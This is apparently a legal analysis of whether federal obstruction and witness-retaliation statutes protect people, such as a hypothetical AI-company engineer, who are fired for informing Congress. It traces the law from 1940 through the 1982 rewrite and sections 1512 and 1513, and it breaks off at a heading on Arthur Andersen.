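# Federal Criminal Law Against Punishing People Who Inform Congress

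## How criminal law could protect someone who informs Congress

Interfering with people who give evidence to Congress has been a federal crime since 1940. The current statutes are in the obstruction of justice chapter of the federal criminal code, alongside the laws that protect courts and jurors, and they carry prison sentences. It is much less clear whether they cover firing an employee for talking to Congress, which is the form of retaliation an employer is most likely to use.

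Suppose an engineer at an AI company truthfully testifies to a Senate committee that the company released a model that had failed an internal safety test. A week later the company dismisses the engineer, citing a reorganisation, and cancels stock that would have vested in the spring. This is economic retaliation, which means punishment through a job, pay, equity, reputation or a lawsuit, without violence or damage to physical property. The engineer is a congressional informant, meaning anyone who gives Congress information, whether under oath at a hearing or privately.

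The money at stake can be large. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, but the same financial pressure would work on a congressional committee's witness.

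### The right to keep the job

Employment is at will by default in every state except Montana. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may end the job at any time, without notice or a reason, and the employee may leave on the same terms (Ali 2026, *Filling in the Gap*). The employer may generally also fire an employee for something they said. The First Amendment does not prevent this because it restrains the government, not private employers, as the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies labour, explains in its account of speech at work.

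The best-known exception to the rule began in the 1950s, when the California legislature called Petermann, an employee of the Teamsters union, to testify. The union ordered him to lie and fired him when he refused. In 1959 a California court held that firing him for this refusal violated the state's public policy, because lying to the legislature was a crime. By the 1980s suits for "wrongful discharge in violation of public policy" were a mainstay of employment litigation.

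The engineer could try such a suit but might not win. Unlike Petermann, who had refused to commit perjury, the engineer chose to disclose something. Most states that allow the claim require a well-defined public policy and conduct that fits one of four categories, which Ali lists as refusing to break the law, performing an important public obligation, exercising a statutory right, and whistleblowing. Answering a subpoena looks like a public obligation, but writing to a senator unprompted is harder to describe that way. Some states, including Georgia, do not recognise the claim. A Georgia hospital fired Catherine Coward, who had been a nurse for eight years, after she told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. The state's whistleblower statute did not protect her because understaffing broke no Georgia law, and she could not bring a public policy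 claim instead. Two dental workers in Ohio, who had reported a dentist for turning up hungover and injuring a patient, lost under their state's statute for much the same reason, but their public policy claim survived.

People who work in AI have described a difficulty like Coward's. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

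Federal law provides no general right to keep a job after speaking to Congress. It protects private employees sector by sector, and *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the U.S. House office that advises on whistleblowing, notes that the technology industry has no statute of its own. Technology workers may be able to rely on other statutes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers workplace safety but allows only 30 days to file a retaliation claim. An engineer who testified about a dangerous model might find that no federal statute applies if the testimony concerned neither investor fraud nor workplace hazards. Even when a statute applies, it usually covers only the employment relationship, so a company can still respond to a disclosure with a defamation suit.

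### Compensation and punishment

Under a civil whistleblower law, a dismissed worker can file a complaint or sue. A worker who shows that the employer fired them because of the disclosure may get the job back, along with lost pay and legal fees. A private right of action is the power to sue under a statute without waiting for a prosecutor.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows what such a law for AI companies might contain. Senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In August 2026 federal protection of this kind was still a proposal. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) examine the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for a group that supports it. They say it would protect disclosures to any committee or member of Congress, and that a worker who won would get reinstatement,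 twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. It is less clear whether the worker could recover the value of cancelled stock, because the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, so they recommend that Congress name equity in the text.

A criminal statute gives the engineer none of this. The government prosecutes the employer, or the manager who gave the order, and the engineer is a witness rather than a party. A conviction brings a fine or prison but does not restore the engineer's job. A court may order a convicted company to pay the victim restitution, but only after a prosecutor has chosen to bring the case and has won it. A neighbouring provision, section 1514, allows a court to forbid harassment while a case is under way, but government lawyers must ask for the order. It protects victims and witnesses in federal criminal cases, so being a witness at a Senate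 hearing does not qualify someone for it.

Gitau and colleagues urge Congress to back civil remedies with criminal penalties, which the bill currently lacks. Companies pay for civil remedies out of company funds, and they argue that this dilutes both responsibility and deterrence when the company is very wealthy. Executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves and could not pass it on to shareholders.

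### Who decides whether to prosecute

The senators who heard the engineer cannot bring the prosecution themselves. Their committee can hold more hearings, subpoena the company's emails and publish what it finds. It can then make a criminal referral. *Introduction to Criminal Referrals by Congress* (2022), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, part of Congress's own staff, describes a referral as a non-binding communication that sets out evidence of a possible crime and asks the Justice Department to pursue it. Outside the ethics committees, almost no rules govern referrals. A committee, its chair or a single member can send one without being convinced that a crime took place. In December 2022 the House committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 referred former President Donald Trump to the Justice Department, naming the witness-tampering statute, section 1512, among others.

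The Justice Department may ignore a referral. A referral isn't binding because it hasn't been passed by both chambers and presented to the president. The Supreme Court has also treated the choice to prosecute as belonging to the executive branch. A referral can still matter, because it may contain evidence that prosecutors have not seen and, if the committee publishes it, may put them under public pressure. Under FBI guidelines, evidence that a crime "may have occurred" appears to be enough to open an investigation.

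A prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a worker bringing a civil suit generally has to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Suppose a jury thinks it about 70% likely that the engineer lost the job because of the testimony and not the reorganisation. That jury should find for the engineer in a civil trial and acquit the company in a criminal one. The AI bill would require even less than the usual civil standard, since the worker would need to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor.

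Employers often contest motive. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. She had raised her concerns inside the company, not with Congress, but a prosecutor in the engineer's case would face the same kind of dispute and would have to prove motive beyond a reasonable doubt.

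### The company and the people in it

Most federal crimes apply to "whoever" commits them, and federal law defines that word to include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. A company acts only through people, so courts attribute its employees' crimes to it. According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the employee must have acted within the scope of his or her duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. In 1985, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a medical laboratory company that had blamed an employee's personal ambition. The court reasoned that the employee's advancement depended on the company's success.

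A personnel director who dismisses the engineer to protect the company's reputation would easily meet both parts. A written policy against retaliation would not shield the company from liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* explains that a company can be liable even for acts it expressly told its employees not to commit. The law is less certain when no single employee has both the knowledge and the intent that the crime requires. If a lawyer who knew about the testimony put the engineer's name on a list of people to dismiss, and a manager who didn't know about it signed the dismissal letter, prosecutors would probably want to focus their case on the lawyer.

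Prosecutors who charge a company can also charge the people who gave the order or knowingly helped carry it out, and the department's policy is to pursue them even when the company offers to plead guilty. Only individuals can go to prison, but a court can fine a convicted company, put it on probation or bar it from some kinds of business. Prosecutors have wide latitude over whether to charge the company. They weigh, among other things, how high in the company the wrongdoing went, the harm a conviction would do to blameless employees and shareholders, and whether civil remedies would suffice. Many corporate cases end in an agreement to defer or drop the prosecution in return for conditions.

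### Hearing, interview or letter

So far the engineer has testified at a hearing, but people inform Congress in several ways. A committee may subpoena a witness, and refusing to appear or to answer is contempt of Congress, punishable by up to a year in prison. More often, a committee invites someone, who comes voluntarily. Committee staff may interview the engineer in private, perhaps months before any hearing or instead of one. Or the engineer may send documents to a senator's office unasked, when no committee is looking at the company.

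The criminal statutes treat hearing testimony, staff interviews and unsolicited letters differently because Congress wrote them to cover different events. Some protect an "official proceeding", which includes "a proceeding before the Congress", as the Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice* (2014) explains. Testimony at a hearing fits that term most clearly, with or without a subpoena. Another provision, in the U.S. Code's *Obstruction of Justice* (2011), protects any "inquiry or investigation" by either House or by a committee. That wording fits a staff interview well if the committee has an inquiry under way, but whether the interview is also a proceeding before Congress is easier to dispute. An unsolicited letter to one senator, which is how many disclosures begin, is the hardest to fit under these statutes, since there may be no proceeding or inquiry for the company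 to obstruct.

### Before and after the testimony

Timing matters as well as the setting, because tampering is meant to stop or change testimony that a witness has not yet given, while retaliation punishes someone for what they have already said.

Three statutes in title 18 could protect someone who informs Congress. Section 1505 makes it a crime to obstruct a congressional inquiry by threats or force, or "corruptly", which means roughly with an improper purpose. Section 1512 prohibits tampering, and the Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Congress* (2010) summarises the methods it covers as violence, intimidation, deception, corrupt persuasion, harassment and the destruction of evidence. Section 1513, *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, has two relevant subsections. Section 1513(b) covers retaliation for testimony at an official proceeding, but only if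 it involves bodily injury, damage to tangible property or a threat of either. Section 1513(e), which dates from 2002, covers interference with a person's job, but only if that person gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence.

If a vice-president had warned the engineer a week before the hearing that anyone who testified would lose their stock, prosecutors would look first to sections 1505 and 1512. But the company said nothing until the hearing was over, so the dismissal is retaliation in the ordinary sense. Of the two retaliation subsections, the first protects testimony but does not cover the loss of a job. The second does cover job loss, but Gitau and colleagues read it as excluding people who report to Congress.

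The two kinds of crime can overlap. If the committee has asked the engineer back for a second hearing, or three colleagues are due to speak to its staff next month, the dismissal both punishes the engineer for past testimony and warns future witnesses against testifying. A prosecutor might then try to charge it as an attempt to obstruct their testimony.

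## 1940 to 1982: injuring a congressional witness becomes a crime

For most of its history, Congress had no criminal statute to use against someone who pressured its witnesses. It relied on its own power to punish contempt, which the Congressional Research Service still lists among the laws against obstructing Congress. Either chamber could arrest, try and jail an offender without a prosecutor or judge. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1821, in *Anderson v. Dunn*, after the House arrested a man for trying to bribe one of its members. The Court added that the imprisonment had to end when Congress adjourned.

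The power also covered people who interfered with evidence. In 1934 a Senate committee investigating airmail contracts subpoenaed the files of William MacCracken, a lawyer who represented airlines, and he let some of his clients remove papers from them. MacCracken argued that the Senate could jail people only to make them comply, not to punish a past act. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), holding that the Senate could punish a past act of a kind that obstructs legislative work. On that reasoning, either chamber might have jailed an employer for firing a witness, because the firing could frighten others out of testifying. But neither case involved such an employer, and contempt was an awkward remedy because the chamber had to hold the trial itself.

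Under a separate contempt statute from 1857, prosecutors could charge witnesses in the ordinary courts for refusing to appear before Congress or answer its questions. The U.S. Congress' *Pub. Res., No. 123* (1938) extended the statute to joint committees of the two chambers. No equivalent statute covered a person who frightened a witness into refusing. Intimidating a witness in federal court, however, was already a crime under section 135 of the Criminal Code.

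### The 1940 Act

In 1939 the House took up a bill, H.R. 6832, to give witnesses before Congress and federal agencies similar protection. Representative Sam Hobbs submitted the House Judiciary Committee's two-page report, *Protection of witnesses before Congress and administrative agencies* (1939), in July. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney reported the bill from the Senate Judiciary Committee without amendment on 3 August (Congressional Record, 1939). President Roosevelt approved it on 13 January 1940, and it is the first law in the U.S. Congress' *Public Laws Enacted During the Third Session of the Seventy-Sixth Congress*.

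The official title describes it as an act "to provide for the protection of witnesses" and does not mention any incident that prompted it. Some inquiries of the time depended on workers willing to speak against their employers. On the day O'Mahoney reported the bill, another committee reported a resolution to increase spending on a Senate investigation into interference with workers' right to organise. The timing at most suggests a link between the bill and labour inquiries, since the bill also covered every proceeding before a federal department, board or commission.

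The Act created two offences. The first was trying to influence, intimidate or impede a witness in an agency proceeding or a congressional inquiry. The second was obstructing, or trying to obstruct, the inquiry itself. Both required the offender to act "corruptly, or by threats or force", or through a threatening letter or other communication. An unsuccessful attempt was enough, so threatening a witness could still be a crime if the witness testified anyway. The maximum punishment was a $1,000 fine and a year in prison.

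Congress wrote both offences in the first federal statute on congressional witnesses to protect an inquiry while it was going on. Neither mentioned injuring a witness for having testified, so the statute did little for someone punished after a hearing. A factory owner who threatened a clerk before the hearing might have broken the law, but one who dismissed him afterwards probably had not, unless the aim was to obstruct the rest of the inquiry.

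### The clause on injury to "person or property"

Congress closed part of this gap five years later with *Public Law 79* (1945), approved on 8 June, which made it a crime to injure a witness "in his person or property" for attending an inquiry or testifying in it. The act protected court witnesses and jurors in the same way. Senator Pat McCarran reported the Senate bill in May, in *Punishment for injuring witnesses or litigants* (1945), and Hobbs reported a companion House bill less than three weeks later, in *Amending criminal code to protect witnesses and jurors* (1945).

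The maximum fine also rose from $1,000 to $5,000 and the maximum prison term from one year to five, which turned the offence from a misdemeanour into a felony. The higher limits applied to intimidating a witness and obstructing an inquiry as well as to the new crime. If two or more people conspired to commit any of these offences and one of them took a step towards it, each faced the same punishment. An executive who agreed with a personnel manager to injure a witness could therefore be guilty even if only the manager acted.

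In a case about a dismissal, the prosecutor would not have had to prove that the employer acted corruptly or used threats or force, because those words applied to the older offences and not to the injury clause. The employer could still have contested the motive, since the prosecutor had to prove that the injury was "on account of" the witness's testimony or attendance. The victim also had to be a party or a witness who had attended or testified. That covered testimony at a hearing but not an unsolicited letter, and lawyers could have argued over whether a person interviewed privately by committee staff had "attended" an investigation.

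The clause remained in force for 37 years. In 1948 Congress reorganised its criminal laws into the present title 18, and the provision became section 1505 with only minor changes of wording, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The section's heading was "Influencing or injuring witness before agencies and committees" until 1962, when Congress added an unrelated offence about antitrust documents and adopted the present heading, which refers to the obstruction of proceedings. The injury clause stayed in the text until Congress repealed it in 1982.

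### Was a job "property"?

The clause could cover economic retaliation only if losing a job, pay or stock counted as an injury to "property". It did not limit the word to "tangible" property, as today's section 1513(b) does. A prosecutor could therefore have argued that money and shares are property in the everyday sense, and that an employer who deprived a witness of them had injured the witness's property.

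A defence lawyer would have had good answers. An employer who ends an at-will job arguably takes nothing the employee owned. The Supreme Court took much the same view of the constitutional rule that the government may not take "property" without due process of law. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) it held that a university teacher on a one-year contract had no property interest in being rehired. Congress had also used broader language in the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that since 1914 has allowed people to sue over injuries to their "business or property". The word "business" suggests that Congress knew how to cover a livelihood when it wanted to. Courts also apply a rule of lenity, which gives defendants the benefit of serious doubt about what a criminal statute means.

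The Supreme Court came closest to answering the question in a civil case, *Haddle v. Garrison*, in 1998, 16 years after the clause was removed. Michael Haddle was an at-will employee of Healthmaster, a home health company. Federal prosecutors charged the company and two of its officers with Medicare fraud. Haddle had cooperated with the investigators and obeyed a subpoena to appear before the grand jury, which ran out of time to hear him. He expected to be a witness at the trial. He alleged that the two officers conspired with a remaining officer to have him fired, to intimidate him and to punish him for attending the grand jury proceedings. A bankruptcy court had barred the two from running the company.

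Haddle sued under a provision that Congress first passed in 1871 to fight the Ku Klux Klan. It lets a person claim damages from people who conspire to injure a party or witness in federal court "in his person or property" for having attended or testified. The lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that because the company could fire Haddle at any time, he had no legally protected interest in keeping his job and so had suffered no real injury.

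The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the provision targeted the intimidation of witnesses and retaliation against them, and that a victim did not need to have lost "property" in the constitutional sense. Tort law, which deals with private wrongs, had long allowed people to recover damages from outsiders who maliciously got them fired. An employer's freedom to dismiss a worker does not entitle outsiders to interfere with the worker's job. Haddle's loss was therefore an injury to his person or property, and his suit could proceed.

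The 1945 clause used almost the same words as the statute in *Haddle*, for almost the same purpose, so *Haddle* is good but not conclusive evidence that the clause could have covered a lost job. *Haddle* was a civil suit for damages, so the rule of lenity played no part. The Court also described the harm as interference by third parties, whereas in corporate retaliation the employer ordinarily makes the decision itself. A prosecutor could reply that a witness's injury is the same whoever causes it, but the old tort cases Rehnquist relied on don't establish that.

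Between 1945 and 1982, firing a congressional witness was at least plausibly a felony. The argument was easiest to make for a worker whose job was not at-will, such as an executive with a fixed contract or a civil servant whom the government could dismiss only on certain grounds. The best-known congressional witness to lose his job in those years was a civil servant.

### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

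A. Ernest Fitzgerald was a civilian management analyst for the Air Force, specialising in costs. On 13 November 1968 he testified before a subcommittee of the Joint Economic Committee, where Senator William Proxmire was investigating waste in military spending. He said that the C-5A, a giant transport plane then in development, could cost about $2 billion more than planned and had run into unexpected technical problems. His testimony embarrassed his superiors at the Pentagon.

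A year later the Air Force announced that it was abolishing Fitzgerald's job, and he left in January 1970. The U.S. Supreme Court later described this as part of a departmental reorganisation and reduction in force, which the Air Force said was for economy and efficiency. But according to Government Executive's *A Whistleblower's Lament* (2006), President Richard Nixon ordered "Fire the SOB" and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did so.

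The evidence that emerged later was more complicated, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) sets out much of it. In December 1969 a reporter asked Nixon about the dismissal. Nixon promised to look into it, then asked his chief of staff to find Fitzgerald another government job. Alexander Butterfield, a White House aide, objected in a memorandum of January 1970. He called Fitzgerald a first-rate cost expert but rated his loyalty very low, and he recommended letting him "bleed" for a while. The White House did not offer Fitzgerald a job.

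In a complaint to the Civil Service Commission, which heard federal employees' appeals at the time, Fitzgerald said the Air Force had dismissed him for testifying truthfully. The commission wanted a closed hearing, and he had to go to court to get a public one, which began in January 1973. The Secretary of the Air Force, Robert Seamans, denied that the dismissal was retaliation but acknowledged receiving "some advice" from the White House, and he claimed executive privilege when asked for more. Days later Nixon told reporters that he had made the decision himself and stood by it. The White House withdrew the statement the next day, saying that the president had confused Fitzgerald with someone else.

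In September 1973, after more than 4,000 pages of testimony, the commission's chief examiner decided that the dismissal had broken civil service rules. He found that the Air Force had removed Fitzgerald for reasons "purely personal" to Fitzgerald, although the reorganisation was supposed to save money. He recommended giving Fitzgerald his old job or a comparable one. But he found that the evidence did not show retaliation for Fitzgerald's 1968 testimony.

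That last finding would have been a serious problem for a prosecutor. Fitzgerald was plainly a witness in a congressional inquiry, and his civil service protections gave him a stronger claim to "property" in his job than most private employees have. But the prosecutor would also have had to prove motive, and even an examiner who rejected the official explanation was not persuaded that the testimony was the reason. Officials might have disliked Fitzgerald for his persistence, his publicity or his disloyalty, all of which were hard to separate from what he had told Congress.

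The Justice Department charged no one over the dismissal. A prosecution in 1970 would have required the department, then led by Nixon's attorney general, John Mitchell, to investigate the Pentagon and the White House. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring federal charges, and less than two remained when the Butterfield memorandum became public in 1973. In September 1974, President Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon for every federal offence he might have committed while in office.

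Fitzgerald eventually got his job back through the civil process. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What, Ernie, Going So Soon?* reports that the Air Force took him back at a lower level in 1974 and that he won his court battle for his former position in 1982.

### Suing under a criminal statute

Fitzgerald also sued Defense Department officials and Butterfield for damages. The courts held that he had waited too long to sue the officials, but the claim against Butterfield survived because Fitzgerald had had little reason to suspect the White House until 1973. In July 1978, more than eight years after his complaint to the commission, he added Nixon and another White House aide, Bryce Harlow, as defendants.

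Fitzgerald sued under the First Amendment and two federal statutes, section 1505 and a 1912 law that protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress. Neither statute expressly gave individuals a right to sue, so he asked the courts to infer one. He argued that Congress had passed section 1505 to protect witnesses, and that a witness injured by a violation should be able to recover damages from the offender. In March 1980 the trial judge ruled that he could take his claims under both statutes to trial.

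The case reached the Supreme Court on a different question, whether a former president could be sued at all. Under an agreement between the parties, Nixon had already paid Fitzgerald $142,000 and would owe another $28,000 only if he lost. At oral argument on 30 November 1981, Chief Justice Warren Burger asked Nixon's lawyer to address whether the parties were seeking a merely advisory opinion. The lawyer then said that the dispute concerned a president's privilege when a private citizen sues over an alleged constitutional violation or "a statutorily inferred cause of action".

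Nixon won by five votes to four on 24 June 1982. The majority held that a president is absolutely immune from damages for official acts, including anything within the "outer perimeter" of the office. It reasoned that private lawsuits would distract presidents from their duties, and that impeachment, the press and congressional oversight would remain as checks on misconduct. The majority assumed, for the sake of argument, that a witness could sue under section 1505, but it would not infer that Congress had meant to allow such a suit against a president.

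The Court decided *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* on the same day. The evidence against Harlow was thin. He had discussed the dismissal with Seamans, and Nixon had said on tape that he vaguely remembered Harlow being "all for canning" Fitzgerald. Harlow and Butterfield claimed the same absolute immunity as the president, but the Court gave them only qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known. The aides also asked the Court to rule that section 1505 created no right to sue. In a footnote, the Court called their argument about the statutes substantial but left it to the lower courts.

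A private company could not have used either immunity, since both protect government officials. If a company had fired a congressional witness before 1982, the witness's suit would have depended on the question the Court left open, whether the criminal statute gave witnesses a right to sue. The suit would probably have failed. The Court had said in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that it rarely inferred a private right of action from a criminal statute, and lower courts have since generally refused to infer one from the federal obstruction statutes. The witness would therefore have had to rely on a prosecutor. The repeal of the injury clause took effect on 12 October 1982, less than four months after the two Fitzgerald decisions.

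## The 1982 rewrite and what it left out

The U.S. Congress' *Victim and Witness Protection Act of 1982* (1982), which repealed the injury clause, was mainly about the victims of ordinary crime. All seven of its opening findings concern the criminal justice system. They mention victims who never hear that the defendant is out on bail, and witnesses who have to share a waiting room with the defendant's family. The act required reports to sentencing judges to describe the harm a victim had suffered, and it let courts order restitution. It also rewrote the laws on witnesses, which covered congressional witnesses too, but the new sections mention testimony before Congress only in a definition.

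The act struck both of section 1505's paragraphs on witnesses, including the injury clause, but kept the more general crime of obstructing a congressional inquiry. Congress made similar cuts to section 1503, which deals with the federal courts. It then created section 1512, on tampering, and section 1513, on retaliation, to cover witnesses in all federal proceedings.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors, describes tampering and retaliation in legislative proceedings as offences "now covered by" the new sections. This description is fair for tampering but misleading for retaliation, because the new retaliation offence was narrower than the old one.

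The new crime, now section 1513(b), covers only bodily injury, damage to tangible property, and threats or attempts to cause either. It applies to retaliation for testifying at an official proceeding, attending one, or producing documents there. The victim need not be the witness, so an attack on a witness's brother would qualify. The maximum sentence was originally ten years and is now 20. A manager who smashed the engineer's car windscreen in revenge for Senate testimony could face that sentence, but cancelling $2 million of the engineer's stock in revenge would probably not be a crime under this section.

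The act defines bodily injury broadly, to include illness, physical pain, impairment of a "mental faculty" and any other injury to the body, "no matter how temporary". A prosecutor could try to argue that a dismissal made the engineer ill. But this reading would turn many distressing decisions by employers into felonies, in a section that otherwise reads as a law against violence and vandalism. The rule of lenity would also favour the employer.

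### Did Congress mean to drop economic retaliation?

In 1982 Congress considered two proposals to punish economic retaliation. Senators John Heinz and Paul Laxalt introduced S. 2420, the bill that became the act, in April. *Omnibus Victims Protection Act* (1982), the record of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 27 May, includes the bill's text. Its retaliation section covered damage to "property", without the word "tangible". A separate clause set a penalty of up to a year in prison for causing economic loss or injuring someone's business or profession, but it seems to have applied only to federal public servants and government contracts.

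On the day of the hearing, Representative Hamilton Fish introduced a House bill, H.R. 6508, that went further. It would have punished anyone who "unlawfully and knowingly" caused a person economic loss to punish them for testifying, and it counted a proceeding before Congress as an official proceeding. The maximum sentence was two years, compared with five for causing bodily injury or damaging property. Fish described five differences between the two bills to the senators, but the economic-loss clause was not among them, so it may have received little attention.

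Even Fish's clause might not have protected the engineer. It applied only to losses caused "unlawfully", and an employer can usually dismiss an at-will worker lawfully. A defence lawyer could have argued that the clause covered a dismissal only if a contract or another statute already prohibited it.

The act that became law in October contained neither clause. It had no offence of causing economic loss, and "property" had become "tangible property". The drafters probably added "tangible" to exclude some kinds of loss, and lost wages are an obvious candidate.

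The Justice Department nevertheless took the position that section 1513 covered the loss of a job. Speaking for the department before a House subcommittee, Knapp (1985), in *Amendments to the Victim and Witness Protection Act of 1982*, gave two reasons. First, taking someone's job takes their money, and damage to their tangible property is the logical consequence. Second, according to the House debate, section 1513 was supposed to prohibit everything the older laws had prohibited and more. Economic retaliation against court witnesses had been a crime under one of those laws, section 1503, before 1982, for which Knapp cited a 1975 appeals court decision, *United States v. Campanale*. It would be odd if an act to protect witnesses had taken away that protection.

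The first reason is weak, because wages not yet paid are not tangible and losing them does not damage any physical thing. The second is better. The old clause in section 1505 and the one on court witnesses both used the words "person or property", so *Campanale* also makes it more likely that firing a congressional witness was a crime before 1982. But courts are reluctant to let the general purpose of a criminal statute override its wording. Knapp conceded, citing two Senate committee reports, that the legislative history supported an argument against the department, and he asked Congress to clarify the language.

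Congress has amended section 1513 several times since then without extending subsection (b) to economic harm. In 2002 it added section 1513(e), which protects people who inform law enforcement officers and specifically mentions interference with their jobs. Congress would have had little need to mention jobs if section 1513 already covered them, so it probably did leave economic retaliation out in 1982. There is little sign that anyone considered what this would mean for congressional witnesses.

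### Threatening a witness before the hearing

Section 1512 would be more useful to the engineer, as long as the company acted before the testimony. Subsection (b) is the part most likely to cover an employer. A prosecutor must prove that someone knowingly intimidated, threatened, misled or "corruptly" persuaded another person, or tried to, and did so with a particular intention. Intending to influence, delay or prevent testimony in an official proceeding is enough. So is intending that someone will withhold testimony or documents, destroy evidence, evade a subpoena, or stay away from a proceeding after being summoned. If the engineer had only a voluntary invitation, the part about ignoring a summons would not apply, but the part about preventing testimony still could.

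A threat to dismiss someone appears to be enough. Subsection (a), which deals with violence, refers to threats of "physical force", whereas subsection (b) uses only the word "threatens". If a vice-president told the engineer that anyone who testified would lose their stock, this would most naturally be read as a threat intended to prevent testimony. It would not matter whether the engineer testified anyway.

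The company might reply that it was only warning the engineer about something it had a right to do. The act's defence for people who encourage truthful testimony suggests that this answer would fail. To use that defence, a defendant must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the conduct was entirely lawful and that its sole purpose was to get the other person to testify truthfully. Congress would not have needed the second condition if lawful conduct could never amount to tampering. S. 2420 had been even plainer, since it referred to lawful conduct that the defendant engaged in "to threaten or to intimidate".

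Prosecutors have not used section 1512 in any well-known case against an employer for threatening to dismiss a congressional witness. A jury convicted Roger Stone in 2019 of tampering with a witness in a House inquiry, but Stone was the witness's acquaintance, not his employer. The argument that the section covers threats to dismiss a witness therefore rests more on the section's wording than on any decided case about Congress.

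The 1982 act also did not clearly cover a company that tried, without making a threat, to talk a witness out of testifying. In 1984 a federal judge in New York held, in *United States v. King*, that simply asking a witness to lie was not tampering, because the defendant had not threatened or misled the witness. An appeals court agreed the following year. Congress responded in 1988 by adding the words "corruptly persuades".

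Courts have disagreed about what makes persuasion corrupt. Some require only an improper purpose, while others look at the method or at what the defendant wanted the witness to do. The Congressional Research Service cites *United States v. Farrell*, a 1997 appeals court decision that held that corrupt persuasion includes trying to bribe someone to withhold information and trying to persuade someone to lie to federal investigators. By that reasoning, a company that offered the engineer a severance payment in return for refusing to testify could be guilty of tampering even if the conversation was friendly.

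### Harassment

Subsection (d) makes it a crime to harass someone intentionally and thereby hinder, delay, prevent or dissuade any person from attending or testifying in an official proceeding. Attempting to do so is also a crime. This could apply to an employer who never explicitly threatens a prospective witness but makes their working life miserable, for example by calling them to one disciplinary meeting after another in the weeks before a hearing.

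Section 1512 does not define harassment. Section 1514 does, for court orders protecting witnesses in criminal cases. It defines harassment as a course of conduct that causes a specific person substantial emotional distress and "serves no legitimate purpose". A court might borrow that definition, which would help an employer with a plausible business reason for what it did. The company could say the disciplinary meetings were about missed deadlines, and the prosecutor would have to disprove it.

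Harassment also carries a much lower maximum sentence than threats or corrupt persuasion. The maximum for harassment was one year in prison in 1982 and is now three. For threats and corrupt persuasion, it has risen from ten years to 20. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for either crime, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is greater.

### What a company may still say to a witness

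The defence for encouraging truthful testimony would protect a company lawyer who reminded the engineer that lying to Congress is a crime. One appeals court thought Congress had mainly intended the defence for judges who remind witnesses of their oath, although the wording is not limited to judges. It does not protect someone who urges a witness to tell "the truth" and then supplies a false version. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2005 case in which a court rejected this defence from a defendant whose version of the truth was false.

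Section 1515(c) separately protects genuine legal representation in connection with a proceeding. It should allow a lawyer to tell a client who works at the company that accepting an invitation to speak to committee staff is voluntary. It is much less likely to protect a lawyer who passes on a manager's threat.

Confidentiality is also no defense under section 1512, because the witness's evidence does not have to be admissible or free from a claim of privilege. If a company threatened the engineer to stop a committee from seeing a safety report, prosecutors could charge it with tampering even if the company had a good argument that the report was privileged. The company could make that argument to the committee instead.

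### What counts as a proceeding before Congress

The provisions of sections 1512 and 1513(b) that could protect a congressional witness require an "official proceeding", but the act does not define "a proceeding before the Congress". A defendant could object that even a committee hearing does not qualify, because one committee is not "the Congress". But that reading would exclude almost everyone who testifies before Congress, and the U.S. Department of Justice treats section 1512 as a broad prohibition that applies to congressional proceedings.

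A private staff interview is a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that it is one step in a committee's proceeding, particularly if the committee has formally opened an investigation and issued subpoenas. But Congress has used broader language elsewhere, both in section 1505 and in the law against false statements, which refers to "any investigation or review" by a committee. The phrase "proceeding before" suggests something more formal, in which a person appears in front of a body with authority to hear them.

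Courts have decided similar questions in other settings. In 2013 the federal appeals court for the western states held that an FBI investigation is not an official proceeding, although the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are divided on this. Judges in Washington who tried people for the attack of 6 January 2021 held that the joint session of Congress to count electoral votes was a proceeding before Congress. Some reasoned that the term implies a formal meeting of the legislature. A hearing fits that description fairly well, but a conversation between two committee lawyers and an engineer in a conference room does not.

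For tampering, the status of the interview may not matter much. Under section 1512(f), an official proceeding "need not be pending or about to be instituted" when the crime takes place. If a manager threatened the engineer before a staff interview because the manager expected it to lead to a public hearing, the threat could still be an attempt to prevent testimony at that hearing. The same would be true if the engineer had only written to a senator so far, provided a hearing was a realistic prospect.

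Whether a staff interview is an official proceeding matters a great deal for retaliation. Section 1513(b) has no similar rule about future proceedings, and the part that protects witnesses applies only when a witness has already attended an official proceeding, testified in it or produced something for it. If a staff interview is not an official proceeding, someone who broke the engineer's arm as punishment for the interview would not have violated that part. State law against assault would still apply.

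### *Arthur Andersen* and the foreseeable proceeding

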